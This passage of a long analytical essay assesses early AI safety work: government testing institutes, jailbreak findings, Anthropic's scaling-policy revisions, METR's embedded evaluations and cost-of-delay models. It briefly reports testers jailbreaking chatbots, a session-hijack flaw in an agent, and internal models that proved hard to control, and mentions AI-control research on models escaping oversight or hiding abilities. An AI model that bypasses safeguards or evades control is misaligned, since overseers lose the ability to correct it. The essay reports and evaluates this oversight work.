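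The American centre has expanded its testing since then. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced in May 2026 that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would give the centre models before release, as OpenAI and Anthropic already did. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models the public has never seen. Companies often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the models can do when they don't refuse.

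Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that this announcement came a day after news that the White House was considering a clearance system for new models. But the American centre was due to receive only about $10 million in 2026. Spread over five years, Britain's £360 million would still give its institute nearly ten times as much each year.

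Testers need enough money because a tester who stops early may wrongly conclude that a model is harmless. In July 2026 the British institute warned that tests with a small computing budget can understate what a model could do in a cyberattack, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

The British institute was still publishing research in late October 2026, including a study of how to keep dangerous knowledge out of biological AI models. But it has no regulatory power, and its researchers don't learn how companies train their best models. American testing also depends on agreements with the companies.

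### What happens when testers find a flaw

Some tests have led to fixes. In 2025 the American centre found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites on a person's behalf. An attacker could use them to take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on other sites, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI patched the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

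The British institute has mostly tested the safeguards meant to stop chatbots from helping with weapons. Its testers look for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer questions it should refuse. Beaumont reports that in 2025 they found dozens of vulnerabilities in OpenAI's and Anthropic's protections against biological misuse. One led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of just fixing that vulnerability.

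Such repairs haven't made any model secure. In the spring of 2026 the institute's testers broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and got hacking tips from it. They have found major gaps in every leading model they have tested. More encouragingly, MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025) reports that breaking in took testers 40 times as long as it once had, according to the institute's first report on trends in AI.

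How much safer people are when a jailbreak takes 40 times as long depends on who is attempting it. A jailbreak that used to take ten minutes would now take nearly seven hours. Suppose 1,000 people would spend ten minutes trying to get instructions for a weapon, but only ten of them would spend seven hours. The better safeguards would stop 990 people but not the ten most determined, who are probably the most likely to build the weapon.

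The companies deserve much of the credit for this improvement, because they designed the safeguards and have their own teams looking for weaknesses. But governments have experts on weapons who can't share what they know with a private company, and in the United States these experts can test models in classified settings. That is the best answer to some critics who, according to Eastern Eye, expected the institute merely to duplicate work the companies were already doing when Sunak announced it.

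None of these published cases led a company to cancel a release, but the institutes are hard to judge because they keep much of their work private. The public can't see the most serious problems they have helped to fix, or any warnings that a company or a minister ignored.

### How a safety framework works

Most frameworks have the same basic structure, which Anthropic calls an if-then commitment. If a model can do a particular dangerous thing, then the company must have particular safeguards in place. Anthropic's rule on biological weapons is the best example to follow through, because the company has had to apply it:

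1. **The threshold.** The rule applies to a model that could significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make a biological weapon.
2. **The test.** In 2025 Anthropic asked small groups of people to draft plans for acquiring such a weapon. Those who had only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had the new model Claude Opus 4 scored 63%.
3. **The safeguards.** Once a model reaches the threshold, Anthropic has to screen questions and answers for dangerous content with separate AI systems, and protect the model better against theft. It calls this set of measures AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3.
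4. **The decision.** If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic had promised not to release the model.

Anthropic couldn't rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, so it released the model in May 2025 with the ASL-3 safeguards switched on as a precaution.

In a review of how the policy had worked, Anthropic (2026) says that having to meet this standard led it to develop better screening methods. That is plausible, since engineers have a strong reason to finish safeguards when missing the deadline could delay a product. But the safeguards were ready in time, so Anthropic never had to choose between keeping its promise and releasing its product.

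Eight days before the release, the company had also changed its policy so that the ASL-3 security measures no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It argued that few employees were capable of such a theft, and that criminals were much more likely to get help with weapons through a jailbreak. The argument is reasonable, but the company was lowering its own requirement just before having to meet it.

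### From a voluntary policy to a legal duty

The idea of company safety frameworks came from the safety movement. In 2023 ARC Evals (now METR), a small group that Christiano's research centre had set up, was working on what it called responsible scaling policies. Anthropic published the first one on 19 September, and ARC Evals published its general proposal a week later. OpenAI published its own framework in December, and Google DeepMind did the same in May 2024.

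That same month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish frameworks too. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds the companies had set. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a 2026 analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund count 11 companies besides Anthropic that have adopted a framework. By that count, at least four of the original 16 had not adopted one.

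Lawmakers then made frameworks compulsory. SB 53 requires large developers in California to publish one and follow it. The European Union's AI Act makes developers of the most capable models assess and reduce severe risks, and allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue. Most leading developers have signed a code of practice that allows them to go ahead with a model only if they judge the risks acceptable.

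These laws still leave much to the companies, which can promise less even though breaking a promise has become riskier. A company that signs the European code sets its own criteria for what is acceptable. SB 53 allows a developer to rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic promised less in February 2026 than it had before. Its first policy, as PC Gamer quotes it, said the system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophe without adequate safeguards, but Version 3.0 dropped that commitment. The table compares the earlier versions with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy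 Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

| | Earlier versions | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if safeguards aren't ready | Anthropic doesn't train or release the model | Anthropic promises to delay only if it is clearly ahead, or if all its close rivals have strong safeguards |
| Security against thieves working for a hostile state | Required at a later safety level | Recommended for the industry as a whole |
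| A model that can do an entry-level researcher's job | Anthropic must make a case that the risks are acceptable | No longer a threshold |
| Safeguards for future models | Set out two levels ahead | Set out one level ahead |
| Public report on the overall risk | None | Every three to six months |
| Outside review of that report | None | Required if a model is highly capable and the public report leaves out important evidence |

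Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had. It gave several reasons for dropping the rest:

- If a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace.
- The thresholds had proved much vaguer than it expected, so it could rarely show governments that a model had crossed one.
- The federal government had done little about AI safety.
- Some of the security it might need later is beyond any single company. The think tank RAND considers the highest level "currently not possible".

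Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

Williams and Freund point out that the promise always had an escape clause, in a footnote. In 2023 it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The much broader 2024 version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protection. OpenAI put a similar clause in its own framework in April 2025.

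Few people seem to have read the promise that way. One longtime critic of Anthropic says its employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that he should hold it to account. Mowshowitz reports in his post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the subject closely think the company broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety promises worthless.

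Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could have forced a very expensive pause. They worry that other companies will weaken their promises without publishing more in return.

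If a pause was always unlikely, dropping the promise to pause removed little protection. In that case, though, employees, journalists and legislators may have trusted Anthropic more than they should have for two and a half years. Sceptics complain that safety frameworks in general reassure people more than they restrain companies.

Anthropic still promises to wait under some conditions, but they don't cover the situation it is most likely to face, in which several companies are close together and some are careless. It says it would "strongly consider" a pause even then. If it goes ahead mainly because its rivals are just as dangerous, its board and an independent trust must approve the decision, and it must explain its reasoning publicly. These requirements are a real check on haste, but a much weaker one than the Seoul promise not to proceed at all, which Anthropic also signed.

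### A threshold that is hard to measure

Anthropic's current policy is already being tested on its threshold for AI systems that speed up AI research. Anthropic will consider the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost. It will also consider it crossed if AI progress reaches double its earlier rate, provided that automation is plausibly a large part of the reason and the pace seems likely to increase further. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, so if a normal year makes AI development 9 times as effective, a year at double speed makes it 81 times (9 × 9) as effective.

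In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. The company's central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

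METR also made its own assessment from inside the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results:

| What METR estimated | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Growth in Anthropic's scores since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, across other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
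| The same, using models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Share of the speedup due to AI | Perhaps 80% |

If progress was twice as fast and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.8 times the earlier rate.

METR's comparison period differs slightly from the one in Anthropic's policy, so these numbers don't prove that the company crossed its threshold. If Anthropic declared that it had, it would need an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report and, if it were also clearly ahead of its rivals, would have to delay its work until it could make a strong case for safety. The evidence is consistent with a speedup well below or well above twofold, so a company that prefers not to declare a crossing can hold off without lying.

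### Evaluators inside the companies

The public knows about the gap between Anthropic's two reports because the company let outsiders see the private one. Earlier, an Anthropic employee had said in an online discussion that he knew of no outside group that could carry out a proper audit. A critic replied that Anthropic could simply give METR better access and let it publish its findings.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot it ran in those months. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and expected the company to revise the public version afterwards.

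In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR staff would have access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic had also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team of six received company equipment and workspace. Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic can't veto what they publish.

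But it can remove confidential information. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the estimates above, METR says it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, and people who want AI to slow down should welcome the redactions. But because of them, readers have to take METR's word for much of what it found.

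SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, questions METR's independence. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it works from a building that also hosts some of those companies' employees. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. He also thinks METR has too few people. The November assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, and METR took no payment for it. He further objects that Anthropic can take back any authority it has granted.

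Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison is too generous to Anthropic, because a bank supervisor has legal authority and METR can only publish. METR was free to tell readers that Anthropic had removed most of the key evidence. Publishing can embarrass a company, as the 1.97 figure did, but it doesn't oblige Anthropic to change a decision.

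OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 are similar. Four groups will each examine an agreed part of its work: METR, Apollo Research, and two that study the inside of AI models, the nonprofit Transluce and the company Goodfire. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to wait before publishing. It's too early to say whether these agreements will change what OpenAI does.

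### Models the companies have held back

Companies have sometimes held back a powerful model. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but didn't release it to the public, because it feared people would use the model to find and exploit flaws in computer networks. The British institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety tests. It published its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely.

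Anthropic's framework probably wasn't the reason for this restraint, although it looks like the kind that frameworks were meant to produce. The policy had never made cyberattacks a formal category. The company had only kept them under assessment, and Williams and Freund found that it had removed even those references in February. Two months later it withheld a model because of cyberattacks. So a company can act cautiously without a written threshold, and a list of thresholds can leave out the danger that turns out to be most urgent.

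*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that by the autumn many employees no longer believed the two companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the companies said these models had been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests. Some of the sources thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees thought their executives were out of touch with how serious the risks had become.

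OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security, and that it might hold back again even to its own disadvantage. The delay is a better sign than any promise because the company gave something up. It also came after Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause, which again suggests that the company's restraint didn't depend on the old wording.

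Anthropic also told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". A company can use an unreleased model to write its code and do its research, and many early safeguards, such as screening customers' questions, do little to make that use safer. The newer risk reports, however, must cover internal models that pose significantly greater risks. If companies increasingly keep their best models internal, testing before release will miss more of the danger unless testers can examine models the companies don't plan to sell.

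### Would governments and companies have done this anyway?

ChatGPT alarmed governments that had never heard of the rationalists, so they would have done something about AI in 2023 or soon after anyway. Some had already started. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, and in January 2023 NIST published general guidance on managing AI risks at Congress's request. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have all set up bodies like Britain's, though they had its example to copy.

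The safety movement probably had more effect on what the institutes did and how quickly they could start. 80,000 Hours lists the British and American institutes among the results of the field's growth, but attributes part of that growth to interest in large language models. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) gives more specific evidence. The funder paid for Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, and LAB-Bench, a set of biology tasks, which testers now use to examine models before release. It also supported Redwood Research's early work on keeping AI systems under control even if they try to escape it, and the British institute now works on that problem too.

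Coefficient Giving wrote this list to attract other donors, so it left out grants that produced nothing. But the tests are in use, and someone had to write them before the institutes could run them. A government starting from nothing in 2023 would have found plenty of experts on bias and privacy, but very few people who had thought about how to tell whether a model was hiding its abilities.

The history of the American centre gives a rough idea of how much time this saved. The Trump administration took office with little sympathy for the safety movement, but by May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos, it was expanding tests and considering clearance for new models. This suggests that even an unsympathetic government would eventually have wanted such tests for national security. If governments would have started testing at roughly that point without the movement, the early groundwork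 brought testing forward by about two and a half years. The true figure is probably smaller, because Sunak's government was much keener than Trump's and might have built something similar within a year or so.

It's harder to believe that companies would have written similar frameworks by themselves. They would still have tested their products, since OpenAI had already asked outside experts to attack GPT-4 before releasing it. But a company has no obvious commercial reason to say in advance which abilities would make it stop. The idea came from METR and Anthropic, and many of the other companies published frameworks only after promising to do so at the Seoul summit, part of the series Britain had begun at Bletchley. Bengio also chaired one of the groups that drafted the European code. Without these people, the laws of 2025 would probably have said more about privacy and copyright and less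 about catastrophes.

California's experience makes it doubtful that legislators would have written stricter rules if they had not been able to copy a system in which companies choose their own limits. Newsom vetoed the stricter SB 1047 and signed SB 53, which required the largest developers to do little more than several of them had already promised.

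## What does delay cost, and when is waiting worth it?

The *cost of delay* is the benefit people miss because somebody acted later, or never, while trying to learn more. For example, if the safety movement's groundwork let governments start testing AI models a year or two sooner, then without it the public would have waited a year or two longer for those tests.

Arguments about whether AI safety backfired rarely mention the harm caused by delay. Only an action can backfire, so a list of backfires can't include a year when nobody acted. A critic can look up Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI, with its date and the reasons for it, but no page lists the grants Open Philanthropy could have made that year and didn't. People also tend to judge harm from acting more harshly than harm from doing nothing, which psychologists call *omission bias*.

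### The vaccine experiment

In 1990 the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine a flu epidemic that would kill 10 of every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent the flu but would kill some children. They asked for the highest vaccine death rate at which people would still vaccinate their own child. Anyone who only wanted the child to survive should have accepted any rate below 10 per 10,000. Baron and Ritov (1994) recount in *Reference points and omission bias* that most people set a limit well below 9, and their average limit was about 5. Some wouldn't accept any risk from the vaccine.

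A parent who will accept at most 5 deaths in 10,000 from a vaccine will refuse one that kills 7 in 10,000, leaving the child with a 10 in 10,000 risk of death. If 10,000 families do this, three more children die.

Baron and Ritov think two habits explain most such results. People find it easier to imagine not doing something they did than doing something they didn't, so they use inaction as the standard of comparison. They also give losses more weight than gains, so a death from the vaccine counts for more than a death it prevents. People's reluctance to vaccinate shrank a great deal when they learned that the children killed by the vaccine would have died of flu anyway. Similarly, American courts can hold a company liable for harm from its vaccine but not for failing to make one.

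*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), a meta-analysis of 21 samples, found an average omission bias of 0.45 standard deviations (95% interval 0.14 to 0.77). The bias was stronger in judgements of morality and blame than in decisions. The meta-analysis also found some sign that journals had favoured positive results.

Omission bias doesn't seem to work through memory. In *No evidence that omission and confirmation biases affect the perception and recall* (Jiménez, Mesoudi and Tehrani, 2020), 202 women imagined a child with symptoms caused either by a vaccine or by the disease it prevents. They rated the symptoms as equally severe and remembered them equally well in both cases. Omission bias may therefore affect whom people blame for the state of AI more than which events they remember.

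Funders and officials may also be less prone to it than parents. In a study of 2,400 people reported by Scientific American, people who played a doctor or a medical director were more willing to choose a risky vaccine than people choosing for themselves, but so were people who played a parent. Nobody has run such a test on people who make decisions about AI.

### A model of acting or waiting

Suppose an action will do 10 units of good with probability 0.6 and 10 units of harm with probability 0.4. Acting now is worth

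0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

Now suppose that waiting would reveal whether the action is good or harmful. We would then act only if it was good, but by starting late we would lose a share d of the benefit. Waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − d) = 6(1 − d)

If the delay loses none of the benefit, waiting is worth 6, three times as much as acting now. If it loses half the benefit, waiting is still worth 3. Waiting avoids 4 units of expected harm and gives up 6d units of expected benefit, where d is the fraction of the benefit lost to the delay, so acting now is better only if d is more than two-thirds.

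The two-thirds depends on the odds. If the action is good with probability p, acting now wins when

d > (1 − p) / p

When an action is 90% likely to be good, we should act now if waiting would lose more than 11% of the benefit. When it is 51% likely to be good, we should wait unless waiting would lose more than 96%. Karnofsky thought one person's safety project was even less likely than that to be good, but he was counting its effects on the entire long-run future, which no amount of waiting would reveal.

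### When waiting teaches us less

Waiting usually gives us better evidence, but not certainty. Suppose that after waiting we judge the action correctly with probability q, whether it is good or harmful, and act only if we judge it good. Waiting is then worth (10q − 4)(1 − d).

| Chance that the verdict is right | Value of waiting if delay costs nothing | Acting now wins if delay costs more than |
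|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 67% |
| 80% | 4 | 50% |
| 70% | 3 | 33% |
| 60% | 2 | 0% |

A verdict that is right 60% of the time is useless, because we already knew that the action was 60% likely to be good.

People may wait for information even when they can't get it. Ritov and Baron's *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (2012 reprint) describes a version of the vaccination choice in which the vaccine endangered only children in a particular risk group. People were more reluctant to vaccinate in this version, even though the overall risk was the same and no test for the group was available.

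Some things we can learn only by trying. Christiano made this argument for RLHF, since researchers couldn't properly study its failures until somebody had built it. In such cases waiting is worth only 2(1 − d), which is always less than acting now. A small trial may be better than either. If we do a tenth of the project now, find out whether it helps, and do the rest later only if it does, the expected value is

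0.2 + 5.4(1 − d)

When d is a quarter, the trial is worth 4.25, compared with 2 for doing everything at once and 1.5 for waiting. MATS started this way, as a part-time student project. But nobody could have tested whether OpenAI would start a race by first founding a version a tenth of its size.

It also matters whether we can undo the harm. If we can stop after suffering a share h of it, acting now is worth 6 − 4h, which beats waiting for a reliable verdict when d, the share of the benefit lost by waiting, is more than 2h/3. A funder who could cancel a bad training course after a quarter of the damage should therefore start now if waiting would lose more than a sixth of the benefit. Other actions can't be reversed. For example, OpenAI can't unpublish the scaling laws, and Open Philanthropy can't close OpenAI. If the harm is permanent and larger than the possible benefit, the case for waiting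 is much stronger. With 15 units of possible harm instead of 10, acting now is worth nothing on average, so waiting for a reliable verdict is better unless the delay would destroy the whole benefit.

### How fast AI is moving

Safety work is most useful if it is ready before the AI systems that need it, so d depends on how quickly those systems arrive. METR tracks this with the *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that the horizon on its mostly software tasks now doubles about every 3.6 months. The best public models have reached 27 hours.

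Doubling every 3.6 months means a tenfold increase in a year. In January, METR (2026) had estimated a doubling time of about 196 days over the long run and 131 days since 2023.

To turn these rates into a value for d, suppose that a piece of safety work is useful only until AI can complete projects that take a person a working year, or 2,000 hours. Suppose also that its benefit is proportional to the time left before then. Getting from 27 hours to 2,000 takes a little over six doublings.

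| Doubling time | Time until year-long projects | Benefit lost by waiting a year |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 40 months | 30% |
| 131 days | 27 months | 45% |
| 3.6 months | 22 months | 54% |

For someone facing the original 60–40 bet, a reliable answer is worth waiting for up to about 27 months at the slowest of these rates, but only 15 months at the fastest. In March 2025, with a horizon of one hour and the long-run doubling time, waiting a year would have meant a loss of about 17%. By this measure, the loss from a year's wait has roughly tripled, partly because AI is improving faster and partly because less time is left.

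The 2,000-hour limit is arbitrary, and some safety work will stay useful long after AI passes it. People also disagree about how well METR's tasks represent real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's results with data from OpenAI and Google about AI doing research inside those companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If the 27 hours were also 33 times too long, AI would need five more doublings, or 18 more months, to reach year-long projects. The loss from waiting a year would then be 30% instead of 54%. Naam also found that the horizon in real work at OpenAI was growing more slowly than in the extrapolations, which would reduce the loss further.

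But progress could also speed up. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR assessed Anthropic and found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR cautions that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

Forecasters have struggled with this uncertainty too. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, guessed that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for a new model, and Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her guess already seemed much too conservative. The 95% interval for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and at the current rate the horizon would take 13 months to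 grow from the low end to the high end. Nobody can know d precisely when the starting point is this uncertain.

Faster progress can also make each month of waiting more informative. Someone who wants to know how the next generation of models will fail can find out sooner than before, which roughly offsets the greater harm from each month of delay. This doesn't help someone waiting for an election, the effects of a new law or the careers of trainees. MATS's director argued against allocating places by lottery partly because the results would arrive so late.

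A funder might also wait because AI will soon do some of the work more cheaply. Waiting for this reason makes more sense for programming than for strategy. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. It therefore makes little sense to put off deciding which research or laws would help because AI might soon decide for us.

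### Open Philanthropy's doubts about policy

Open Philanthropy deliberately held back from some AI policy work. In 2020, its *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* explained that the organization often couldn't tell whether achieving a particular policy goal would be good or bad. For example, tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might make a catastrophe less likely, or it might give an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. Open Philanthropy called this problem "sign uncertainty" and said it had no concrete list of goals that it expected to help.

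In its own example, such doubts double the cost of each unit of expected benefit. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing. The expected benefit is 40 units, or $25,000 per unit. If there is also a 20% chance of 100 units of harm, the expected benefit falls to 20 units, or $50,000 per unit. A funder with a fixed limit on cost per unit might then reject the grant, even though it would do good on average.

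While it waited, Open Philanthropy funded other work. It listed 37 grants since 2015 that were at least partly for AI governance, including research into which goals would help, scholarships, and advice for governments. In the model's terms, it was paying to improve q. But the list also includes the $30 million grant to OpenAI, whose effects seem to have been no more certain than those of a regulation.

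The delay in backing particular laws probably did little harm before ChatGPT came out, because few politicians would have been interested. Open Philanthropy's article opens with a case that suggests delaying the underlying research might do more harm. As the Soviet Union fell apart in 1991, two American foundations paid for a study of what might happen to its nuclear weapons. The researchers briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who could build support for a law within about a month because the research was already done. By 2013 the resulting programme had dismantled more than 7,600 warheads.

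### The neglect of politics

When politicians became interested in AI in 2023, the safety movement was less prepared than it could have been. Three of the 17 experts McLean interviewed thought it had underestimated its chances of winning over the public and getting laws passed. For years, most people in the field had considered policy a dead end. Jamie Bernardi, one of the interviewees, attributed this partly to a general mistrust of governments. Holly Elmore, another interviewee, suspected that people had persuaded themselves that the technical work they enjoyed was the best way to save the world.

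California's laws give a rough idea of how much delay matters. If advocates had had a modest bill ready when ChatGPT came out, it might have passed in the autumn of 2023, two years before Newsom signed SB 53. Two years is close to the longest delay the neglect could have caused in California, because this estimate assumes that the bill would have passed at the first attempt. The state would have gained two years of published safety plans and incident reports, at a time when models were less dangerous than they are now.

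There is a good argument that it was right to wait. A commenter on McLean's interviews thought the early rationalists had so little aptitude for politics that they would probably have failed, and might even have caused several more events like the Puerto Rico conference. The commenter blamed that conference for OpenAI, though the evidence for the connection is weak. The model supports waiting if it improves the odds. Suppose a clumsy campaign has a 40% chance of doing good, and one run by experienced people has a 60% chance. Acting now is then worth −2 and acting later is worth 2(1 − d), so it is better to wait however much value is lost to the delay.

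That is a reason not to have sent essayists to lobby Congress in 2010, but it doesn't justify waiting a decade to find better lobbyists. The commenter suggests the right time came when people with political talent started to join the movement, but advocates could have tried to recruit them sooner. Open Philanthropy was funding AI work at a Washington defence think tank by 2017, so suitable people could be found well before ChatGPT.

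### Money that arrived late

In 2025 Coefficient Giving admitted that it had been slow to act on its view that better AI models were making technical safety research more valuable, and said it was now "playing catch-up". Its yearly commitments to technical safety, security and training rose by $183 million between 2024 and 2025. If all that extra money should have come a year earlier, and a year's delay reduced its value by 17%, the loss was equivalent to about $31 million in grants.

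The true figure is probably lower, since the total covers more than technical research, there may not have been enough good projects in 2024, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had also paid for some of the work. But the 17% is based on the assumption that the work will stay useful until AI can do year-long projects. If the work was needed sooner, the delay did more harm.

By 2026 money was no longer the main constraint. Coefficient Giving says it is now limited mostly by staff time. In 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, Luke Muehlhauser, one of the funder's managing directors, estimates that a new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Without that person, he says, the money would usually sit in an account for another year. If a year's delay reduces the value of grants by 30% to 54%, each job left unfilled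 for a year loses the equivalent of $9 million to $54 million in grants.

Muehlhauser was trying to recruit people, and the grants a funder doesn't get round to may be less promising than those it makes. One commenter on his job advertisement asked why Coefficient Giving couldn't just give another $10 million each to five well-known organisations. Muehlhauser replied, without discussing particular groups, that some want money from other sources, some have just had a grant, and others are waiting for someone to review them.

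Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, told 80,000 Hours about one grant that she thinks probably wouldn't have happened if the funder had been slower. It went to two researchers who had left a major AI company and used the money to start a new organisation. Both had other offers.

Coefficient Giving has since sped up. Twelve days after its first conversation with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million for him to set up an institute. Even at the fastest rate in the table, a 12-day wait loses less than 2% of the benefit. For the 60–40 bet, a two-week review is worth doing if it is right just over 60% of the time, but a year-long review would have to be right at least 83% of the time. Quick checks are therefore nearly always worthwhile. Some grantmakers told 80,000 Hours that they regret grants they now consider harmful, including advocacy grants that caused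 a political backlash.

### The unilateralist's curse

A person who is deciding whether to act should also consider how many others could have done the same thing and chose not to. In 1859 many people could have released rabbits in Australia. Thomas Austin, a landowner, released some because he thought a few would do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this example to illustrate that when any one member of a group can act for everyone, the person who acts tends to be the one who most overestimates the benefits, even if they all want to do good.

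In their model, each person estimates the value of an action with a random error whose standard deviation is 1, and acts if the estimate is positive. If the true value is −1, one person working alone would act by mistake 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person acts is about 50% with four people and 58% with five. If the five followed a majority vote, they would act only 3% of the time.

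The remedies Bostrom and colleagues suggest include sharing information, voting, and requiring a higher estimate of the benefit before acting alone. They also describe a successful case of waiting from 1974, when American biologists agreed to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The moratorium had a clear purpose and ended within a year, at a February 1975 conference where the biologists settled on safety guidelines.

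The founding of OpenAI fits the pattern fairly well. Many people worried about AI, and some thought another company would increase the danger, but Musk, Altman and their colleagues needed nobody's permission. Training courses are a poor example, because one more course doesn't commit everyone else to anything. The curse is therefore a reason for caution about a few large, irreversible actions, but a weak reason for delaying most of what the field does. The model also depends on people making independent mistakes. If they have all read the same books, the chance that at least one of them makes a mistake grows more slowly as the group gets larger, but a vote is also less likely to correct a mistake they share.

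Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not support their advice. Much of what people now regard as progress began with someone who ignored the majority, which is the main point of the reply *The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good*. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone did them good.

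The same problem occurs in reverse when any member of a group can block an action, because the most pessimistic member then decides for everyone. AI safety came close to this when it depended on one large funder, Open Philanthropy, because projects it turned down often had few other sources of funding. More funders would make it less likely that one funder's mistake stops a good project, but more likely that one of them funds a bad project that all the others rightly refused.

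## What does the net record look like when both sides are counted by the same rules?

The net record of early AI safety work combines very different things, including fellowships, laws, the founding of companies and years when nobody acted. Two people can agree on all the facts and still get opposite totals because they include different things or measure them differently. So it helps to settle some rules before adding anything up.

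| Rule | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| List the actions before looking at how they turned out | Counting only the memorable ones |
| Compare each action with what would have happened without it | Crediting or blaming people for things that were coming anyway |
| Use the same standard of attribution for credit and blame | Calling RLHF inevitable when discussing ChatGPT and a breakthrough when discussing alignment |
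| Count each effect once | Letting three programmes claim the same researcher |
| Give inaction a score too | Treating people who did nothing as harmless |
| Give ranges | Hiding the fact that the total could be positive or negative |

The rule about listing actions first is hard to follow now that everyone knows what happened, but old documents help. Open Philanthropy's 2020 list of its AI governance grants, for example, predates ChatGPT. Such lists leave out informal actions, though. No funder recorded Yudkowsky introducing Hassabis to Thiel, and that introduction may have mattered more than most of the grants.

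### When everyone says someone else would have done it

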